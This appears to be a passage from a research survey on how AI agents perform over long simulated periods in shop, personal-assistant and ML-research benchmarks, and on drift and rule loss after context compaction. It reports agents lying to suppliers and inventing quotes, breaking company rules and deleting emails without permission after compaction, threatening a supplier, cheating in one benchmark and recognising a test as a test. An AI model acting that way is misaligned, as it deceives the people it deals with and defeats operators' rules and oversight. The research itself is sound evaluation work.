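According to Andon Labs, the best models all use tools at a steady rate throughout the year, without signs of decline, and get good prices by negotiating hard or finding better suppliers. Steady tool use is a matter of coherence over a long run, but getting good prices is a business skill that would also show in a week-long test.

If the leaders work steadily to the end, most of the gap between them and $63,000 probably comes from purchasing and strategy. Claude Fable 5.2's result fits this. 新智元 reports that Fable placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, bargained weakly, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. If a drink sells for twice its normal wholesale price, paying 40% more for it cuts the profit on each sale by 40%. Taking 40% off GPT-6 Astra's profit would leave a balance of about $9,500, close to Fable's $9,628. The match may be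 a coincidence, since the true markups are unknown and Andon Labs also found that Fable's memory did not keep up.

But five runs are too few to rule out rare breakdowns. If all five runs of a model go well, its true chance of collapse in a simulated year could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. A user who wants an agent to run a shop for a year would need many more runs to learn how often it fails.

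Bargaining scores also depend on how the simulated suppliers respond to pressure and lies. In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than Opus had actually been paying. In another, a supplier matched a quote that Opus had invented. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra earned more than Opus without ever lying, so a high score does not require deception, but deception may raise the scores of models that use it.

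*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which simulates a year of online retail, removes part of this problem. A fixed program decides every supplier's price and concession, and a language model only puts the decisions into words. The benchmark also scores six capabilities separately from total earnings. Among 18 models with five runs each, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, multiplying its starting money by about 14, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt as early as day 17 because they ran out of money while waiting for their first payment, which has little to do with losing coherence over a year.

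The direct way to separate the two factors would be to give every agent in Vending-Bench 2 the same fixed wholesale prices and measure how much of the gap between models remained.

### MerchantBench and delayed feedback

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop in which agents choose products and prices but do not haggle with suppliers. It uses 98,843 real products from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace, and a year of demand for each. An agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, and can list up to 50 products. It gets a turn every 12 simulated hours, or 730 turns in the year.

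The agent holds no stock. When a customer orders, the shop immediately pays the supplier for the product. The supplier normally takes up to 47 hours to dispatch it, and transport takes up to 72 more. The customer's payment, or a refund or bad review, can then take another week. The agent may therefore wait 12 days, or 24 turns, to learn that a product it listed was a bad choice, but it can see a supplier's price rise or delisting as soon as it looks.

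Shi and colleagues tested eight models with two harnesses, ReAct and Hermes, with three runs each. ReAct gave the model little beyond the shop's own tools, including a memory file. Hermes added more extensive memory, planning and the ability to run code. They also tested a simple rule-based program and three people with no experience of online selling, who each played the full year over five calendar days.

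| | Final net assets (yuan) | Tool calls | Lowest activity in any 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 217,610 | 8,311 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,366 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 4,831 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 7,257 | 99% |
| Rule-based program | 24,480 | 3,236 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | 6,560 | 660 | 31% |

The last column is the share of turns with at least one tool call during the least active 30-day period of the run. The best combination of model and harness earned 27% as much as the humans, and the rule-based program beat 6 of the 16 combinations.

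Steady activity alone does not explain success in these results. With ReAct, GPT-5.6 Sol was active almost all the time and made nearly as many tool calls as the humans, but it ended with less than a fifth of the humans' assets. It processed 996 orders at a profit margin of 51%, while the humans processed 9,442 at 35%. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, the combination with the highest average assets, varied widely between runs and skipped more than three quarters of its turns in its quietest month. Some skipped turns are harmless, since there may be nothing to do in a given 12 hours. The measure also counts a useless check as activity.

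Still, several runs failed because the agent stopped working or acted on a false belief for months:

- Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover. It took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 turns, although it could still have listed new products.
- On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the end of the run as day 285 and stopped filling empty places in the shop. It noticed the error only after day 285 had passed.
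- Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. In the simulation, demand for each product was independent, but the agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to 3 on day 322.

In the last two cases, the wrong belief persisted because the agent kept it in memory. The date error corrected itself because it is clear whether a day has passed. The theory about customers was harder to disprove from the shop's sales, because many other things also affected sales.

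### VibeLifeBench and weeks of personal assistance

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), by Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, uses a simulated clock for 200 everyday tasks, such as planning a family trip, following a dispute with a landlord and coordinating a renovation. The median task covers 29 simulated days, and 17 tasks cover more than 60. The agent works with imitation services such as email, a calendar, a bank and a flight-booking site.

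Each task follows a script of events, with a median of 36 per task. Messages from the user, reports from services and notifications give the agent a turn. About a fifth of all events are silent changes, which do not give it a turn. For example, an airline may mark a flight as delayed without telling anyone, and the agent can find out only if it checks the booking during a turn started by another event. In one task, a trip to Japan with the user's parents, the agent must also notice that the mother's passport expires too soon, arrange a doctor's letter for the father's insulin, and ignore a fraudulent request for a visa fee.

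A program then checks what the agent left behind, including bookings, notes and emails. The score is the share of these checks that the agent passes, weighted by importance. The researchers ran seven models three times on each task using OpenClaw. Claude Opus 5 scored highest with 32.5 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 30.1, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came last with 21.1. Every model was weak at keeping records that later steps depended on, and the best pass rate on those checks was 28%.

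All seven models did worse later in a task. Opus 5 passed 52% of the routine checks in the first third of the timeline and 38% in the last third, and the other six models fell by about 10 to 15 points. Part of the fall may come from the tasks themselves, because late checks can depend on earlier changes, so an early mistake can cause several of them to fail. The researchers did not place the same check at different points in the timeline, which would have separated this effect from a decline in the models' own performance.

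The number of simulated days, by contrast, had almost no correlation with the score across tasks (+0.02). This is consistent with the assumption behind counting only effort, that waiting does not in itself make a task harder. The evidence is limited, though, because most tasks last between 25 and 35 days, and the simulation can compress two quiet weeks into a single stage. Such extra days add nothing to the agent's history, so they could hardly affect the model.

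### What a simulated clock can and cannot test

Simulations are good for testing memory and planning over many linked decisions. A run of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so researchers can afford to repeat the simulated year, and they don't have to wait a real year for each run. Every model also faces the same rules, which makes the comparison fairer than one between real shops on different streets.

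The length of the simulated period can be a misleading guide to how much the agent does. A Vending-Bench 2 run has 3,000 to 6,000 messages over 365 simulated days, or about 8 to 16 per day. The first version counted messages to the agent as well as the agent's own. If the second does the same, the agent takes only about 4 to 8 actions per simulated day. It takes them without a break between days, so the simulated year is one continuous working session. An agent running a real business with the same workload would be idle for most of each day, and its harness would have to preserve its files, timers and logins all year.

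These simulations also leave the agent few decisions about when to check. In Vending-Bench 2, new email arrives only overnight, so checking the inbox twice in one day is pointless. In the first version, the tool that ends the day advances the clock only to the next morning, so an agent cannot oversleep by three weeks in one step, as Claude Haiku did in ReLiveGym, where agents chose their own waits. MerchantBench gives the agent a turn every 12 hours, and in VibeLifeBench the script determines when the agent gets a turn. An agent could do well in all of these simulations and still poll every five seconds, or forget to set a timer, when waiting for a real delivery.

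The simulations include only the interruptions that their designers thought of. Andon Labs added late deliveries and supplier failures to Vending-Bench 2 after running real vending machines, which makes the simulation more realistic, but an agent can learn to expect such events. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test itself. 新智元 reports that it recalled details of the demand formula from the original paper, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, and suspected that the people it traded with were not real. If its small orders came partly from this suspicion, its score is weaker evidence of how it would run a shop that it believed to be real. A good simulated year also does not guarantee a profit in the real economy. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 online businesses, which were started by three leading models, lost money.

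Designers could close some of these gaps while keeping the simulated clock. They could let the agent choose how long to sleep, deliver mail at any hour, and keep charging rent when the agent stops responding. They could also shut the harness down between simulated days and restart it from its saved files to test whether the agent can resume.

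## Research tasks that wait on training runs

Agents doing machine-learning research have to wait for models to train. A researcher may need ten minutes to change a training script and then several hours of training to find out whether the change helped. These waits are easier to plan for than waits for a supplier's reply, because their length is fairly predictable and there is often other work to do meanwhile. But they are expensive, because the hardware costs far more per hour than the agent.

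### How much of the time research agents wait

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the waits in a 104-hour project. Four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 took a small language model that had only learned to continue text and taught it to follow instructions and solve problems, a process called post-training. Each agent had a server with eight GPUs, the processors that do the training. The agents raised the model's average score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3, close to the 66.5 scored by the developer's own post-trained version.

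The agents were working for about 9% of the time and waiting for their jobs for 87%. A typical turn lasted 4 seconds, while a typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation 26 minutes. Each agent ran several jobs at once, so jobs occupied the GPUs for 93% of the available hours. Less than 1% of GPU hours were idle time spent waiting for an agent. The harness sent each result to the agent as soon as it was ready, so the agents used no tokens while they waited.

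The project also tested whether agents could resume work after an interruption. The computing platform took back three of the four servers during the run, and each affected agent continued on a new server from its saved record after a break of 11 to 69 minutes. The agents lost 23 GPU-hours of work to the interruptions, out of more than 3,000.

Other projects involve longer waits. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that submitted about 150 jobs over roughly ten weeks. The median run took about 2.5 hours, but some runs took several days. *AgentJet* (2026), a paper on software for reinforcement learning, reports that single experiments often take more than 10 hours.

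### What a faster agent gains

Suppose a project has 3 hours of work and 7 hours of training, one after the other. A person finishes in 10 hours. An agent that is ten times faster at the work finishes in 7.3 hours, a gain of only 1.37 times. With W hours of work, T hours of training and an agent that works s times as fast as a person,

gain = (W + T) / (W/s + T)

If training takes 70% of a task's total time, an agent that did the rest instantly would finish the task only 1.43 times as fast (10/7). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The limit changes if the researcher can rearrange the training.

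| Training | Person | Agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 7-hour run after the work | 10 hours | 7.3 hours | 1.37 |
| One 7-hour run, with 2 of the 3 hours of work done during it | 8 hours | 7.1 hours | 1.13 |
| Seven 1-hour runs at the same time | 4 hours | 1.3 hours | 3.1 |
| One run at a tenth of the size | 3.7 hours | 1 hour | 3.7 |

Working during the run reduces the agent's advantage, because a person can also do two hours of slow work during training without lengthening the task. Parallel runs increase the advantage, but they need seven times as many GPUs and only help if no run depends on another's result.

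Smaller runs save time without extra hardware, but a result from a tenth of the data may not hold at full size. If the agent has to confirm the result with a full run, the project takes 8 hours, longer than before. Even with that full run, small runs save time when there are several options to compare. Training five candidates at full size, one after another, takes 35 hours, while five small runs and one full run of the winner take 10.5.

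In the project by Zhou and colleagues, each agent worked for a little over 9 of the 104 hours. A model twice as fast would have saved less than 5 hours, and probably much less, since the agents did most of their work while jobs were running. Better-chosen experiments could have saved more time, because they would have required less training.

### Benchmarks with a fixed time budget

METR's RE-Bench (2024) was an early attempt to compare agents and human experts on such work. It has seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning, and its time limits include the time programs take to run. METR also uses these tasks to calculate time horizons, which requires deciding whether each attempt succeeded. Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of human runs that lasted 7 to 9 hours. They rate every task at 8 hours, which includes any time the experts spent waiting for training.

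Whether agents or people do better can depend on how much time they are given. In *PaperBench* (2025), both tried to replicate published machine-learning papers. OpenAI's o1 was ahead of the human experts early on, but the experts overtook it after 24 hours. The model is now old, and the comparison covered only four papers. The experts also worked part-time over as long as four weeks, so they could let programs run between sessions. If the comparison counted only their working hours, it left out that running time.

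*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 10 hours and one GPU to post-train a small language model for a particular test, using every combination of four models and seven tests. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent. The models it trained had a weighted average score of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% before training and 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. *TrainExplorer* (2026) later reported 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 under the same limits.

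Most agents stopped long before the 10 hours were up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually stopped within 2 to 3 hours. For two other models, the researchers reported average times at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Model and reasoning effort | Average time used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, low | 3 h 45 min | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, medium | 4 h 3 min | 19.7% |
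| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, high | 5 h 29 min | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, medium | 53 min | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, high | 1 h 39 min | 17.8% |

Among agents with the same harness, those that ran longer tended to score higher. This does not prove that stopping early lowered the scores, because an agent that still has good ideas has more reason to continue. Changing the time limit is a better test. With a 1-hour limit, agents scored about 10 to 12%. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the 10-hour limit, while Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off after about 5 hours. Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned it because agents often stopped before 10 hours.

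Agents gave up early in METR's older tests too. Kwa and colleagues attributed 16 of o1's 32 failed runs and 8 of GPT-4's 31 to abandoning the task prematurely.

In one run from PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 misjudged how long training would take. It had almost 10 hours left when it began preparing to train a model to write code. It started training on 203,178 examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours, and the job timed out after 5 hours 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete. The progress display would have shown the problem after five minutes, but the agent changed its plan only after the timeout, with less than 4 hours left. It then trained on 20,000 examples, which raised the model's score from 0% to 28.7%, and a later run on 30,000 examples raised it to 37.3%.

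An agent can also lose a run by ending its session too soon. Rank and colleagues found that Claude Code sometimes assumed that background jobs would finish after its session ended. In this set-up they did not, so the researchers added an instruction to let every process finish before writing the last message.

### Idle GPUs and unnecessary runs

*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents used their hardware, which a benchmark score does not show. It gave agents simulated GPUs that replay recorded training runs in real time, so an agent that starts an eight-hour job has to wait eight hours. Because the right answer to each task is known, the paper could compare how long an agent took to reach it with how long a careful schedule would take.

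Without help, agents using eight models spent 52% of their GPU time on work the answer required and 22% on unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. A quarter of the runs that reached a supported answer took at least twice as long as the careful schedule.

In one task, the agent had to choose among nine optimizers, which are methods for adjusting a model during training. Eight of them failed the task's rule within their first half hour, so a careful engineer could have stopped those runs and finished in 4 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 trained every candidate to the end, which took 50 runs and 19 hours. Its GPUs were busy 93% of the time, a high rate of hardware use, although much of that training was avoidable. The agent's tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520.

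Other delays came from starting jobs in the wrong order. Three tasks asked for about forty evaluations, one of which took 8.1 hours. A careful schedule can finish everything in 8 to 9 hours, but this requires starting the long evaluation within the first hour. In 32 of 38 runs, agents started it later, and most of the GPUs then stood idle until it finished.

Agents also slept when there was work to start. In three runs of another task, Claude Opus 5.5 trained the same 16 models, but the fastest run took 1.74 hours and the slowest took 3.68. In the slowest, all four GPUs were idle for two hours between two batches. Across all runs of this task, 25% of GPU time was idle when a training job could have started, nearly always because the agent was sleeping or waiting for something else.

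These figures do not show how much GPU time research agents waste in general, because Pakhomov and colleagues tested 28 realistic tasks and kept only the nine on which agents wasted time even with simple help. Their comparison schedules also used the actual job lengths, which the agents often had to guess.

One way to reduce idle GPU time is to tell agents to keep the GPUs busy. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) includes the instruction "All GPUs must be working at all times" in its guidance for agents, along with advice on stopping runs early. When Pakhomov's team added a similar sentence to their tasks, the share of GPU time spent idle while a job was ready to start fell from 5.9% to 0.5%. But unnecessary work rose from 21.3% to 26.3%, since agents can easily keep GPUs busy by running every available job. A job scheduler, which starts waiting jobs automatically, had a similar effect.

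A harness that makes the agent plan first worked much better. Before any job starts, the agent writes down what each job is for and which early results would make other jobs unnecessary. An ordinary program then starts and stops the jobs and wakes the agent only when a result needs judging. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected six options within half an hour, which cancelled 21 of the 36 planned evaluations. It finished in 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours in a run without the harness.

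Across five models, the harness cut the extra time agents took, compared with the careful schedule, by 82%. The researchers had tuned it on the same nine tasks, so it may help less elsewhere. It also could not correct a bad plan. On the task with eight GPUs, every plan underestimated the length of the longest job relative to the others, by a factor of 1.4 to 12. In another task, 17 of 48 agents completed all 49 available training runs, although the careful schedule stopped after 24.

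*LLMZero* (2026) describes a simpler way to end bad runs. Every 15 minutes, an agent compares the current run's progress with the best completed run and decides whether to continue. It stopped 62.1% of runs early, which saved an estimated 40 to 60% of GPU time. Checking this often makes sense even under a cost model like the one for deliveries, because an hour of wasted training costs far more than a few checks. However, the agent may stop a run that starts slowly but would have finished with the best result.

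### Six days to answer a research question

Most of these tasks have a score that the agent can try to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that have no such score. Their team, CRUX, took the questions from two unpublished papers and asked an agent to write its own paper on each. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. CRUX calls this a shadow evaluation.

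Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, had $3,000 for model fees, separate credits for GPUs, and five days, which the team later extended to six. The agents searched the literature, repaired broken GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help with the engineering only for one bug in the harness. But reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, mainly because the experiments were poorly chosen and did not support the conclusions.

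The agents also left much of their budget unused. One spent just over a third of its money for model fees and the other about 40%, although both could check their remaining time and money at any moment. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again.

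Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents cannot accurately estimate how much they can do in an hour, because they learned from texts about people. This fits Garikaparthi's finding that models overestimate how long their own work will take. A person might need 42 hours to read the literature and try three methods. An agent can do the reading and coding much faster, but its training runs take as long as anyone else's. If it finishes early and treats the exploration as complete, it gives up time it could have used for larger experiments.

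These projects lacked larger experiments. The agents rejected promising ideas after tests on small or artificial data sets, although they had days left to run better tests. They were able to wait for a long run, since one of them started a nine-hour test on three GPUs near the end, but it had abandoned its more ambitious ideas long before then.

When CRUX repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and the same budgets, the agent made the opposite mistake with its money. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours of its allotted time left. Most of the money went on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. An agent on a long project therefore has to ration several budgets that run out at different speeds, because waiting for a training run uses up hours but almost no tokens, while trying out many ideas uses up tokens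 much faster than hours.

The evidence comes from only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the outcome, because the agents were weakest at judging what to test.

### What a fixed-budget score measures

When an agent has a limit of 10 hours on one GPU, its score measures how good a result it can get from that hardware before the deadline. This depends on its research skill, its choice of training runs, and whether it keeps going. The score does not measure effort, because training may take up most of the 10 hours. It does not measure runtime either, because an agent that stops after 2 hours is scored on the same scale as one that uses all 10.

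How much an agent's speed and its skill in using compute matter depends on the length of the training runs. Suppose a task has a 10-hour limit, and each attempt takes a person 1 hour of work followed by 2 hours of training. The person can complete three attempts. An agent that works ten times as fast can complete only four, because each training run still takes 2 hours. If the agent could also recognise a bad idea after half an hour of training, it could try up to 16 ideas in the same time. Skill in using compute can therefore matter more than speed, and it may have little to do with the length of task the agent could complete without waiting.

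The limit also affects which experiments an agent can run. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes 24 hours and one GPU as the standard setting for two widely used benchmarks. A training run of several days, like the longest ones in the ten-week project, would not fit in that time, so these benchmarks cannot test whether an agent would wait for such a run and then use the result correctly.

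Benchmarks could separate some of these factors by publishing the time and compute each agent used with its score. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which tracks agents' attempts to train a small language model more efficiently, lets readers compare the best results that different models reached within the same budget, and greys out runs that ended before reaching that budget. To estimate effort as well, a benchmark would need to record when its human baseliners were working and when they were only waiting for a run to finish. RE-Bench's 8-hour tasks could then be listed with both the time spent working and the total time.

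## Experiments on what makes agents drift over long runs

Agents in simulated shops and research projects forgot instructions, kept false beliefs for months or gave up early. Those runs cannot show whether the passage of time caused these failures, because a longer run usually also involves more text, more compactions and more changes in the outside world. Controlled experiments that vary these factors one at a time show that an agent's earlier mistakes, lost instructions and outdated facts can each cause failures. None of these experiments leaves an agent idle for hours or days to test whether the wait itself affects its behavior.

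### Four possible causes

Suppose the shop's agent orders stock on Monday and mishandles the delivery on Friday. There are four possible causes:

- **Elapsed time itself.** Four days have passed.
- **Accumulated text and errors.** The agent's context now contains many more messages, including a wrong calculation from Tuesday.
- **Loss through compaction or poor notes.** A summary left out the supplier's promise of a refund.
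- **A changed world.** The supplier has moved the delivery to Saturday.

Elapsed time alone cannot alter the model. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token from two things, the text in its context and its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training:

P(next token | context, weights)

Time does not appear in this expression, so if the context and the weights are the same on Friday as on Monday, the probabilities are the same too. The agent may still answer differently, because the harness usually picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, but that could also happen after a one-second wait. If the KV cache expires during the wait, the server recalculates it from the text and gets the same values, apart from tiny rounding differences.

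Time can therefore cause drift only through the other three causes. Checks and timestamps add text to the context, the extra text may trigger a compaction, and prices change during the wait. A long wait can also cause problems outside the model's context, for example if a login expires or the provider replaces the model with a new version.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep an assigned goal while running a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, gave the agent one of two goals, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each step represented a quarter of a year, in which the agent received new share prices and could buy and sell. Each share suited only one of the goals. The agent also received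 news and emails that favoured the other goal, such as complaints from investors, but never an order to change its goal.

The drift score compares the agent with one that faced no pressure. If the agent without pressure put 80% of its available money into the right shares and the agent under pressure put in 60%, the score is 0.2. The researchers ran each test 20 times with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

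When the system prompt only stated the goal, the models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal. Much of the drift in this test therefore depended on how firmly the researchers worded the goal.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit first, as a means to its emissions goal, and then return to that goal without a reminder. All four models drifted more when the first phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, even when the first phase had lasted 64 quarters and filled over 90,000 tokens. The models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy shares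 they should have avoided.

The 64 quarters represent 16 simulated years, but the agent received them as 64 rounds of text. To test whether the length of the text alone caused drift, Arike's team replaced the first phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower on almost every measure. They then replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences, and drift rose with the number of these replies. They concluded that agents mainly copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

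The first result is good evidence that distance from the instructions is not the main problem. The second result is weaker evidence, because an agent that copies meaningless sentences cannot trade, so it gets the maximum drift score even if it understands the goal as well as before.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Its drift score runs from 0 (all the money in the right shares) to 1 (all in the wrong ones). Over 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift.

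The newer models did worse when they had to continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, given its full history and the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. In the longest test with a switch of goals, only GPT-5.1 did so. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell the shares they had inherited.

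This could affect operators who save money by using a cheap model for routine checks and having a stronger one take over for decisions. But in the first test, every model that took over continued the same GPT-4o mini run. A similar test in a simulated emergency room also suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

Menon's team also changed the system prompt partway through a run without telling the agent. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A shop owner who edits the agent's standing instructions during a wait should probably also tell it about the change in a message.

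### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula qᵏ for an agent's chance of getting through k waits assumes that its error rate stays constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that the error rate can rise even in a very simple task. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added that number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, and accuracy per turn fell as the run went on.

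To find out why, the researchers gave models edited 100-turn histories with different shares of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on the next addition. Because the histories had the same number of turns, any difference in accuracy came from the errors.

Even with an error-free history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. This effect almost vanished in models with over 200 billion parameters. But both large and small models made more mistakes when the history contained more mistakes, which Sinha's team calls self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

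Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found no references to those answers.

Later work shows that reasoning is not always enough. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and asked them to check these before writing their own. The table shows the share of correct answers on 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

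| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

When shown a wrong draft solution, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 6 percentage points on four sets of competition problems, and sometimes lost nothing. Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points. Telling a model that the draft was wrong generally did not restore its score. On an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions also resembled the wrong drafts in structure.

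Qwen3 resisted wrong answers in the running-total task but not in this one, perhaps because a wrong total is only a number, which the model can ignore when it looks up the next value, while a wrong solution contains an argument that the model may partly reuse. An agent's history resembles the solutions more than the totals, since it contains reasons and plans as well as results.

The number of errors also matters. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 10 to 42% after one earlier mistake and by 24 to 62% after five. Models became more confident after seeing an answer in their context, even a wrong one. This pattern would fit Claude 3.5 Haiku's increasingly wild threats to its supplier in Vending-Bench, but only a rerun without the first mistake could confirm the connection.

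Longer runs may still make errors more likely even when the agent has made none so far. In an experiment with small models, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) counted only steps that followed an error-free history. One type of error occurred in 3 of 2,682 steps before step 200 and in 5 of 385 afterwards, a rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. Results were similar on a second machine. The evidence is weak, because only five of these errors occurred after step 200 on each machine and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data.

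The effect is clearly smaller in stronger models, but these tests do not include the leading models of late 2026. Most of the tests are also short problems with one right answer, so they do not measure how much one bad order would affect a shop's next thirty orders.

### Rules lost in compaction

After compaction, the inbox agent tested by Wang and colleagues deleted emails without permission, usually when the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested more directly whether a missing rule causes such failures. An agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, did unrelated work, and then got a request that would break the rule. The study covered nine rules and seven models.

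No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, models broke the rules in 30% of runs, almost two-thirds of the 47% rate for agents that had never received the rules.

Chen then separated the effect of compaction from that of history length, using one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke no rules when its context held the full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when it had a summary that left the rule out, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. But 5,900 tokens is a short history, so agents might still overlook a rule in a much longer one.

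In another test, one model wrote the summary and a second model acted on it. The table shows how often the second model broke the rule, with 15 runs for each combination.

| Author of the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM reliably followed the rule when it worked from its own summaries, but broke it in more than half of the runs with other models' summaries. An operator who tests only how well a model follows rules could miss this problem, because the harness may use a different model for compaction.

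Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not destroying a live database, which models tend to respect without instructions. The shop owner's $500 spending limit is an arbitrary company rule, and violations of a similar rule about purchases over $100 rose by 43 points in Chen's tests. Compaction did not affect rules in the system prompt, because the harness kept that part of the context unchanged.

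Long tasks need more than one compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tracked three anti-cheating rules in a task where agents had to rebuild a program from scratch. On average, the summaries were missing 0.92 of these rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. If every compaction had dropped the same share of the remaining rules at random, about 2.9 would have been missing after the tenth. Some rules therefore survived much better than that, at least partly because the models differed. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries were missing 0.51 rules on average, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex's.

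Losing the rules hardly affected the agents' scores. When the researchers made compaction more frequent, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same, because the agents could reread their own files to see what they had built. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would not detect the loss. Losing the rules also did not start the cheating, which began before the first compaction.

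Compacting earlier might help. In one of the data sets used by Wang's team, summaries kept about 90% of planted instructions from conversations of 10,000 tokens, but that share fell as conversations approached 100,000 tokens, although the summaries stayed about the same length. However, compacting more often also creates more chances to lose something.

### Agents restarted from short notes

The experiments on goal drift and self-conditioning used long, complete histories, but a shop's agent that wakes up after four days may start from half a page of notes. One could therefore object that we can learn little about such agents from these experiments. Some evidence supports this objection, since models in the running-total task made fewer mistakes when Sinha's team removed their earlier turns. If drift comes from copying a long pattern of behaviour, notes that leave out the pattern should also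 prevent the copying.

A counterargument is that notes pass on their author's mistakes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts. They stopped each task partway through and had one of 12 models summarise the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary, with its files and the rest of its environment unchanged. It could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed.

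The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12. The tight limit on actions probably caused some of the failures, because a second attempt can need a few more steps even when nothing is missing.

Failures took two main forms. When a summary left out something important, the agent was more likely to repeat finished work, which could use up its remaining actions. When a summary stated a guess as fact, the agent was more likely to stop early with a wrong answer. Guesses stated as fact appeared in the summaries of 57% of the runs that ended early and 46% of those that ran out of actions.

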